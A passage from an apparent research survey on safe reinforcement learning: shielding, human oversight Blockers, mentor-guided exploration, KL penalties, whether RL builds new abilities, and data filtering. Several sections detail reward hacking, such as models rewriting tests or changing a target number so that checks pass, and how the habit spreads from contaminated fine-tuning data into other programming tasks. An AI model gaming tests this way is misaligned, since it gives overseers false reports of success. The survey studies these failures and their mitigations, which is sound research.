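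*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots pursue goals among hazards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that multiplier methods stayed within the safety limits there more consistently than CPO did, and that neither approach guarantees that any single run through a task will be safe. Safety-Gymnasium replaced Safety Gym as the common benchmark in 2023. CRAX followed in 2026 and runs its simulations 25 to 180 times faster.

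Tomilin and colleagues used that speed to compare seven safe RL methods and PPO, a standard RL algorithm that ignores cost. They trained each algorithm on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten runs per level of each task and 500 million steps per run. The table gives results for PPO and four of the seven safe RL methods.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Tasks where the final policy kept to the limit | Tasks where it earned the most reward while safe |
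|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 12% | 2 of 24 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward at a fixed price | 50% | 1 of 24 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a Lagrange multiplier | 96% | 2 of 24 |
| P3O | Raises a penalty after violations | 71% | 8 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each policy update | 83% | 6 of 24 |

PPOLag kept to the cost limit most reliably, but it seldom earned the most reward. These scores describe only the finished policies. Tomilin and colleagues also tracked four methods through training on the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid robot has to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. All four ended within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training, and P3O's average overshoot across all of training was larger than the limit itself. FOCOPS never exceeded the limit, but it barely learned the task.

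A policy can also remain dangerous after training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained PPOLag to drive a simulated car to a goal and found a catastrophe rate of 13.2% over 1,200 test episodes. Adding signals from a model that interprets images lowered the rate to 12.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a newer method with negligible violations on every task in the same collection except the car task.

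### Checking each action

Shielding puts a checker between the policy and the world. The policy proposes an action, and the checker predicts whether it could lead to a forbidden state. If so, the checker substitutes a safe action. This protection starts with the first step of training and applies to every action, rather than only on average. But the checker must intervene while a safe action still exists. For example, it has to slow a car down before the car is going too fast to stop in time. That requires a good model of what each action will do.

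*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) argues that a shield, or safety filter, need not make the final policy worse if it allows every action that is actually safe. In tests on Safety-Gymnasium, approximate filters greatly reduced or eliminated safety violations during training, and the policies performed at least as well as those from standard constrained methods.

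*RECREG* (2026) tests a shield that relies on recovering from danger, and its results are less encouraging. On a Safety Gym navigation task, an unconstrained learner earned 22.2 points with a violation rate of 5.6%, a multiplier method earned 19.1 with 1.1%, and the shielded learner earned 17.3 with 0.5%. In a harder version of the task, the shielded learner earned 7.9 points, over 60% less than the unconstrained learner's 20.6, and still had a violation rate of 2.1%.

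### What human blocking costs

Often nobody can write a rule that identifies every dangerous action, but a person may recognise one on sight. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested human oversight in three Atari games. The researchers defined certain outcomes as catastrophic: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defences in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. For the first 4.5 hours of training, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The policy received a penalty for each attempt. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours.

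The policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game without oversight, but with it they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still far from zero.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. The game has a loophole that lets a player who dies at the right moment repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy found another, by running along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the Coyote. The Blocker let this through, presumably because the scene looked unlike its training images, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels among the 20,000 training frames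 and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Random exploration was enough to find the gap, even without any information that a Blocker existed, and the reward for dying then reinforced the behavior.

Saunders and colleagues compared blocking with a version in which the policy received the penalties but could carry out the catastrophic actions. In that version the catastrophes never stopped, so training with penalties did not make the Blocker unnecessary. To find the cause, they counted how often a trained policy in Pong attempted a catastrophe that the Blocker then stopped. It did so about 1.2 times per 100 episodes while training continued, and 0.3 times once they froze the weights. When the frozen policy also always took its most likely action, the attempts ceased. During training, the probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion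 and 0.3. They attribute this to gradual forgetting, because as the policy got better at avoiding catastrophes, it had fewer experiences of them to learn from.

The method also takes a lot of human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for each observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But once the policy had learned to avoid catastrophes, $\rho$ rose to around 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a policy that was already this careful would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game in which the policy might need 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous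 ledges, they estimated at least a year of watching.

According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), methods in robotics that combine learning with human intervention generally still need an operator to watch, decide when to step in and supply the correction. The paper's system gives those jobs to a second learned agent and keeps a human ready to take over. That should save labour, but the second agent may miss unfamiliar dangers, as the Blocker did.

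### Why trying everything ends badly

A better classifier would have helped in Road Runner, but some of the conflict between exploration and safety has nothing to do with the quality of the checker. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for agents that meet a standard called strong asymptotic optimality. Such an agent must eventually do as well as possible in every environment $\nu$ that a computer could simulate:

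$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\; V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1}$$

$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the agent's expected future reward given its history so far, and $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ is the most that any policy could expect from the same point. Requiring the first to match the second is a forgiving standard, because an agent that has fallen into a pit can meet it by doing as well as any policy could from there.

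The proof assumes that the real environment never offers close to the maximum reward forever. If the agent tries some sequence of actions 50 times and then stops, its experience is also consistent with another environment in which the 51st attempt brings maximum reward forever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again. The same argument applies after any number of attempts, so an agent with this guarantee tries every sequence of actions infinitely often, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

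If one of those sequences destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, the agent's chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and less than 0.005% after 10,000. The agent can avoid this only if destruction becomes inaccessible, meaning that it no longer gets recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer harm itself. They proved a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average.

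The theorem doesn't cover capable learners that explore too little to guarantee finding the best possible behaviour. One of the three researchers behind it recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he gave up any guarantee of finding the best possible way to live. Cohen and colleagues point out that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its starting beliefs, can also decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. A language model trained by sampling has no such guarantee either, since it leaves most possible responses untried. Much of RL theory avoids the difficulty by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake, which is reasonable for a video game but not for surgery.

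### Asking for help

As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. It usually takes the action that looks best given its current beliefs, but it sometimes hands control to the mentor, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn from this. Cohen and colleagues proved that this probability falls to zero over time and that Mentee's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

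They also tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid in which each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee consulted the mentor on about 7% of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The proof does not make Mentee safe in general, because it can still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

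Plaut, Zhu and Russell worked out when a learner can stop asking for help in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). In their model, the payoff $\mu_t$ is the chance of getting through step $t$ without catastrophe, so the chance of surviving all $T$ steps is the product $\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_T$. The learner never sees these payoffs and can only ask the mentor what to do in the current situation. They wanted the learner's chance of survival to approach the mentor's while the share of steps on which the learner asks falls to zero.

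In general, a learner that rarely asks its mentor for help cannot reliably avoid catastrophe, even if the mentor never makes a mistake. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action, so knowing the correct action in one region doesn't help the learner in another. The learner has to guess in any region where it has not asked. Suppose there are 10,000 regions and a million steps, and the learner asks only a few hundred questions. In this construction, a wrong action adds an average risk of just 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is below 1 in 100,000.

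The learner can succeed if the world is more orderly. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's rule belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, with some technical conditions on how situations arise. They also assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$, then for any other situation $x'$

$$\big|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

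so the risk of borrowing advice from $x'$ is at most proportional to its distance from $x$. Their algorithm learns an approximation of the mentor's rule and mostly follows it. It asks at random now and then, which keeps mistakes infrequent. It also asks whenever the current situation is far from every one in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take, which limits how dangerous a mistake can be.

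The guarantee weakens quickly as situations become more complicated. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, then over $T$ steps the number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, and the added risk of catastrophe shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with $n = 1$ means about 100,000 questions and an added risk of about 1%. With $n = 10$, the figures are about 720,000 questions and 52%. These are upper bounds, and a real learner might do much better, but they give little assurance for a robot with a camera, because each image takes many numbers to describe.

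Avoiding catastrophe is also not enough, since a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result to learners that must also earn reward. In their example, a learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. It cannot tell which is which on its own, but it can ask a mentor who knows. Under assumptions like those of the earlier paper, they proved that a learner's average reward can approach the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often, even if it can never start over.

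### Staying close to a reference model

In language model training, the reference model does a job a little like the mentor's. Developers already know roughly how it behaves, so they charge the policy for departing from it. For a given prompt, the policy $\pi$ is trained to increase

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $y$ ranges over all possible responses. The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. CPO also uses KL divergence, but measures it from the policy of the step before, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. Here the comparison is always with the same frozen model.

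A little algebra shows where this objective leads. Define a new policy by

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the best possible policy is $\pi^*$, which multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

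Suppose the reference model produces a cheat once in 10,000 responses, and the cheat earns 1 point more than every other response. Training to the optimum multiplies the cheat's odds by $e^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, and the cheat ends up in 69% of responses. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the factor is only 7.4, and the cheat's share rises to only about 0.07%.

The change is this abrupt because the penalty for making the cheat nearly certain is about $\beta \ln(10{,}000)$, or $9.2\beta$, while the gain in reward is 1. Cheating therefore starts to dominate when $\beta$ falls below roughly 0.11. The effect of $\beta$ depends on its size relative to the reward. If the cheat were worth 3 points instead of 1, the model would cheat in about 4% of responses at $\beta = 0.5$.

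The penalty holds back rare good answers in the same way. On the competition problem that Clay and colleagues studied, 3.9% of the model's answers were initially correct. The table shows the formula's results for that starting rate and for the cheat, as separate problems in which success earns 1 point and everything else earns 0.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Cheat that starts at 0.01% | Correct answer that starts at 3.9% |
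|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 23% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.9% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A $\beta$ of 0.2 would work fairly well here, because the correct answer starts out 390 times as common as the cheat. If the model solved a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, the cheat's column would also apply to the correct answer, and no value of $\beta$ could encourage one while holding back the other.

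The formula is more reassuring when a cheat and an honest solution to the same problem earn equal reward. Both get the same multiplier, so they keep their original ratio at the optimum. A cheat that starts out 390 times rarer than the honest solution stays 390 times rarer, whatever the value of $\beta$. The danger is again greatest on problems the model can't solve honestly.

In theory, the penalty can do more than delay reward hacking, because it changes where training ends up. If $\beta$ is well above the tipping point, the cheat stays rare however long training continues. Below the tipping point, the penalty can only slow the cheat's growth, and a weak penalty may look effective in a short run because the policy hasn't yet reached its end point.

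Policies trained with a KL penalty still go wrong in practice. Chua and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, list reward hacking despite a KL penalty among the known failures of training on human feedback. Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, gives an example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty. Between steps 1,400 and 1,550, the estimated divergence rose from −0.09 to 2.89 and the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. (True KL divergence cannot be negative, but an estimate from a limited sample can.) Maity attributes this to the policy exploiting flaws in the learned reward, but a successful hack would have raised the reward, so this looks more like a general breakdown. Either way, it shows that a penalty in the objective does not guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model.

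Maity also tried a penalty that applied only when the policy drifted in one direction. The share of steps with an estimated divergence above 0.2 fell from 55.9% to 28.6%, and average reward fell from 0.689 to 0.672. Both versions had two sudden drops in reward of more than 20%. Maity had also changed the networks that estimate future reward, so the new penalty may not have caused the small drop in average reward. A cleaner test would train several copies of one model with the same loophole but different values of $\beta$ until their cheating rates stopped changing. Measuring their success on hard problems with no loophole would show how much each value of $\beta$ had reduced their ability.

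## How much is settled before reinforcement learning begins?

The reference model in a KL penalty is usually the model that RL started from. Even without a penalty, the first rollouts all come from that model. So earlier training may determine most of what RL can find. Researchers have argued about this since 2025, mainly over whether RL gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at things it could already do.

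### Counting attempts

The argument turns on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that is right 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@$k$ measures how reliable the model is when $k$ is small, and whether it can find a solution at all when $k$ is large.

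Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often a random $k$ of them would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) drew 64 attempts per problem. If two of the 64 are correct, pass@8 is about 24%.

On a set of problems, one model can have a higher pass@$k$ than another at small $k$ and a lower one at large $k$. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and RL raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts per problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

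### The case that RL only selects

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead of its trained version at $k = 128$. In the researchers' own training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On a competition set from 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

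Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in that competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has about a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems the base model rarely solved. In five of the six cases they could judge, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. The sample is small, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is very unlikely.

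In the same study, distillation (fine-tuning a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one) raised pass@k above the base model's at every $k$. The base model could evidently learn to solve more problems, but RL on its own attempts had not taught it to.

Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, had a base model write an answer and checked which token its RL-trained version would have chosen at each position. Across four pairs of models, the choices differed at roughly 1% to 4% of positions, mostly where the base model's prediction was uncertain. The trained model's choice fell outside the base model's five most likely tokens at no more than 0.12% of positions.

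When the researchers corrected the base model at these positions, its accuracy rose to exactly the trained model's level. This was almost inevitable because both models always chose their most likely token. A base model corrected at every disagreement therefore produces the same answer as the trained model.

Their other experiment is more informative. They took 50 mathematics problems that the base model sometimes solved, saved 20 attempts at each, and trained a small add-on to the network to favour the uncertain choices that had led to correct answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised average accuracy over six tests from 35.1% to 47.2%, for about $5 in computing. Two publicly available RL-trained versions of the same model scored 41.0% and 48.5%, at estimated costs of $600 and $6,300. The method still uses rewards and advantages, so it resembles a single round of RL on saved attempts, but it shows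 that most of the improvement on these tests needed no exploration beyond what the base model already did.

A base model can be very unlikely to produce a solution even when each token in it is fairly likely. If a 1,000-token answer depends on 20 choices, and the base model gives each right choice a 20% chance, it will make all 20 about once in 100 trillion attempts, even though every token in the answer would count as one the model already gave a substantial chance.

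### The case that RL can build

Some of the opposing evidence comes from longer training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarises a 2025 project, ProRL, which argued that models trained with prolonged RL can solve problems that the base model can't, even with extensive sampling. Such runs are hard to keep stable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes one run in which programming scores suddenly dropped, and others in which progress stalled while the KL divergence jumped. The developers responded by resetting the reference model.

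Resets like these weaken the limit that a KL penalty imposes. Training to the optimum, resetting the reference model to the new policy, and training to the optimum again applies the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which is the same as halving $\beta$. The cheat from the previous section began at 0.01% and earned 1 extra point. With $\beta = 0.2$, it would reach 1.5% after one full round, 69% after two and over 99.9% after four.

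Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on an artificial language so that they would know exactly what it had seen before RL. The language's rules replace one symbol with a string or turn the string back into the symbol. The model first learned single steps, and RL then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right final symbol within 256 tokens. On harder problems, the step-by-step solution was too long to fit within that limit.

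Before RL, the model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, but after RL it reliably solved them within 16. It had learned to combine steps. For example, if one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", the model could turn "bae" straight into "a". These shortcuts became common only after about 5,000 training iterations and overtook single steps at around 12,500, so a shorter run would have missed most of the change. The training mix also included many problems that the model could solve one step at a time, so it had rewards to learn from at the start.

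Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked less well. It copied every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO compares successes with failures. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, suppose a feature appears in $k^+$ of the successes and $k^-$ of the failures. The update then pushes that feature in proportion to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

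If an invalid step appears in one of four successful attempts and six of twelve failed ones, its score is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO makes the step less likely, whereas training the model to copy the successful attempts would make it more likely.

### When RL has something to work with

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that the dispute has no general answer, because the answer depends on what the starting model can do. Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G. Qu fine-tuned three small models differently, then trained them all with the same RL, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows single-attempt success before and after RL.

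| Fine-tuning before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

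The two Qwen models knew both operations perfectly, but RL had nothing to reward because they never produced a complete solution. After they were given a hundred examples of mixed sequences, they did. *Select and Improve* (2026) found much the same with chains of algebra problems. RL extended a model's ability from two-part chains to longer ones, but only if the fine-tuning data had included some two-part chains.

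On the test problems alone, Gemma looks like an exception, because it solved none of the 150 in 64 attempts each before RL, yet improved to 47.6%. Qu found in the training logs that it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before RL. A developer checking for a dangerous skill could therefore draw 9,600 samples without seeing it, and RL could still develop it.

Results on larger models also depend on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) often fell in mathematics. But on a planning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, it rose from 34% to 51%, and single-attempt success rose from 3.8% to 9.9%. The trained model used fewer distinct strategies per question, 2.66 on average compared with 3.24 for the base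 model. In 12.7% of its answers, it used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model may still use some of these strategies, since one that it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time.

Agents that use tools may gain more from reinforcement learning, because a long task offers more chances to combine steps, but the evidence so far is thin. Zhai and colleagues trained a model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the first. With 64 attempts at each problem, the trained model solved 81 of 100 and the base model solved 77. They describe this as a real expansion of ability, but the trained model solved five problems the base model missed and missed one it solved, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. *KARL* (2026) reports a trained search agent that did better in two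 attempts than its base model did in sixteen, though the base model might have caught up if given several hundred attempts.

The loss of variety also results partly from what trainers choose to reward. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, train for pass@k directly. Their method gives a correct answer credit equal to the chance that the other $k-1$ attempts all fail, which is $(1-p)^{k-1}$ for a problem the model solves with probability $p$, before a correction for the average. With $k = 8$, that chance is 93% for a problem the model solves 1% of the time and under 1% for one it solves half the time. On one mathematics model, the method improved average pass@256 by 5.2% over an earlier method with the same aim. It would presumably favour a rare cheat on a hard problem just as strongly as a rare correct solution.

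### Leaving an ability out

If RL has trouble supplying an ability that the starting model lacks, developers can try to keep dangerous abilities out of the starting model. The first row of Qu's table gives a small example, in which models that had never seen G got nothing from RL. Clay and colleagues fine-tuned models away from their film quotation until it no longer appeared in 10,000 samples. Qwen2-7B, which had climbed to 99.9% without this fine-tuning, then stayed at 0.00% throughout RL with all-or-nothing reward.

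O'Brien and colleagues tried this on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. Attempts to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats were much less successful than with models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information placed in its prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

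Dropping whole documents also wastes harmless text, since a long article may contain only a paragraph or two of concern. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep than dropping documents did. Token filtering was also more effective in larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

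Qu's second row shows that a small amount of the right data can undo a gap. After training on three hundred mixed sequences, the F-only models had learned enough about G for RL to raise their success to between 17% and 40%. Yet before RL, the same models scored between 0% and 1% when asked to perform G by itself, so a test of that skill would have suggested they still lacked it.

Developers can also add data. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models with extra synthetic documents about AI systems. More documents about well-behaved AI lowered the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and more about badly behaved AI raised it. Later training weakened both effects without removing them. This fits the idea that a model draws its character from the characters in its training data. However, the scores came from questions about what the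 model would do, so they do not show whether such a model would ignore a loophole during RL.

### A few cheating examples

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, traced reward hacking from the fine-tuning data into RL. They used a small programming task based on a number game, in which the model has to combine all the numbers it is given, using ordinary arithmetic, to reach a target. The model gets two files, one for its answer and one containing the test, and returns edited versions of both, so it can cheat by rewriting the test to always pass or by changing the target. One model, asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 is 175 and changed the target to 175.

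The training reward was 1 if the test passed, plus a small amount for correct formatting. Khalifa and colleagues also calculated a true reward, which was 1 only if the answer solved the original problem. They did not use it in training, and they counted an attempt as a hack if it passed the test without earning the true reward.

Eight open models first went through RL without special preparation. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat. The others got better at arithmetic.

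For the next experiment, they fine-tuned the models on solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They collected about 16,000 solutions and, following common practice, kept the 15,599 that passed the test. o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it could not find an answer, and those attempts also passed, making up about 1.2% of the final set, or fewer than 200 examples.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated, but several started cheating within the first 100 steps of RL. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had stayed honest in the first experiment, eventually cheated on 96.3% of problems when it always chose its most likely token and on 85.0% when it sampled. Its true reward fell as cheating increased, so cheating was replacing honest solutions that the model had been able to find. Qwen3-8B also started cheating, but more slowly. The cheating rate stayed near zero for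 Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B.

The share of cheating examples seems to matter more than their number. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended up cheating about 80% of the time with all three sets, though it got there sooner when the share was higher. The 5% set contained 100 hacks, fewer than the set that had left the same model cheating less than 20% of the time. The two Qwen models cheated on about 19% and 40% of problems after training on the 5% set, and on 45% to 52% after training on the others.

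The examples also influenced how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test in almost every hack, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had discovered cheating through RL alone, changed the target every time and never the test. These are different models, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

The habit also carried over to ordinary programming problems. Khalifa and colleagues gave the models short programming tasks from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and showed them a few of the tests for each task. Another model then judged what share of the solutions that passed these visible tests had been written just to pass them, for instance by listing the expected outputs. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after RL, and for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B it rose from 4% to 41%. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning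 to 17% after RL. On a harder set of problems, the three models ended between 10% and 14%. The models had not practised listing outputs in the number game, so they had learned something more general than how to rewrite one file.

### Cleaning the data or correcting the model

Khalifa and colleagues then compared ways of preventing this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One removed every cheating example before fine-tuning and left the RL unchanged. The others kept the contaminated data and changed the RL. In one of these, inoculation prompting, the researchers point out the loophole in the training prompt and remove that instruction afterwards.

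| Change | Cheating | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before fine-tuning | Near zero throughout RL | Reached about 0.78, the highest of all |
| Deduct 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a hack | Below 20%, lowest with large deductions | Recovered and kept rising |
| Inoculation prompting | Almost none without the instruction | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Mild instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Settled near 0.4 |
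| Strict instruction not to edit the test | Below 20% | Fell to zero |

The low true reward under inoculation prompting makes some sense, because the model cheated on nearly every training problem, as the prompt encouraged, and so had little practice at arithmetic. The collapse under a strict prohibition is harder to explain. It shows that a low cheating rate is not enough to call an intervention a success, since a model that solves nothing also has a low cheating rate.

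Reward penalties worked well here, reducing cheating on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. But even with the largest deduction, a hack earned 0.25, while an honest failure earned nothing. Under standard GRPO, if one attempt cheats and the rest of the group fail, the size of the cheating attempt's reward doesn't affect its advantage, so the deduction has no effect. It only makes a difference when some attempts in the group succeed honestly. This model could solve many of the problems, but the same penalty might do very little on harder ones.

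Clean data also had an advantage in this comparison. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was one of the models that did not learn to cheat without examples, so RL on it was fairly safe once the examples were removed.

### What a filter has to recognise

The contaminated data had already been through a filter that kept solutions that passed the test, but the cheats were designed to pass it. The second filter worked because anyone can check whether an expression equals 57. Most software has no such exact check, and a developer who had one would probably use it as the reward.

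Even so, filtering can take less work than checking during RL. Filtering requires one accurate judgement of each example in a fixed dataset, whereas training directly on the true reward requires one for every rollout. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a penalty can use a simpler signal, because every hack in their task involves editing something the model should have left alone, and a program can detect that by comparing files. They recommend filtering where someone can verify the data, and penalties otherwise.

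Filtering pretraining data requires even more foresight. Someone has to decide which subject is dangerous before training an expensive model, and then find it in a vast amount of text. That is feasible for a subject like the biology of dangerous viruses, which has its own vocabulary. Reward hacking is hard to separate out because it uses ordinary programming steps, such as replacing a function or editing a file, and a model trained without them would program poorly. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct needed no examples of cheating to come up with changing the target, only a problem it was stuck on and the ability to edit the file.

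## Do the choice and order of training tasks matter?

The training task affects whether a model gets stuck and whether it can cheat by editing the file that checks its answer. Developers can prevent such edits, or choose problems the model can often solve honestly, so that training rewards honest solutions more often. They also choose the order of the tasks, and a habit learned on one task may carry over to the next.

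### Problems the model can solve

Wong and colleagues measured the effect of difficulty in a study with three tasks, training Qwen3-4B ten times per condition. The runs differ in their random seed, which mainly changes the order of the training problems. The first task is the programming task with the replaceable test function. The second is the medical chat, in which half of the patients' leading questions suggest a correct diagnosis and half a wrong one. The third asks for a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. Its reward increases with both the number of facts and their accuracy, and the model learned to add many facts at the expense of accuracy.

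The difficulty experiment used the programming task. The untrained model attempted each problem 16 times, and three training sets of 992 problems were then built. The model started with a success rate of 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium set and 49% on the easy set. The loophole and the final test problems were the same for all three. A run counted as hacking if cheats outnumbered correct answers, or if the model's answers had broken down altogether.

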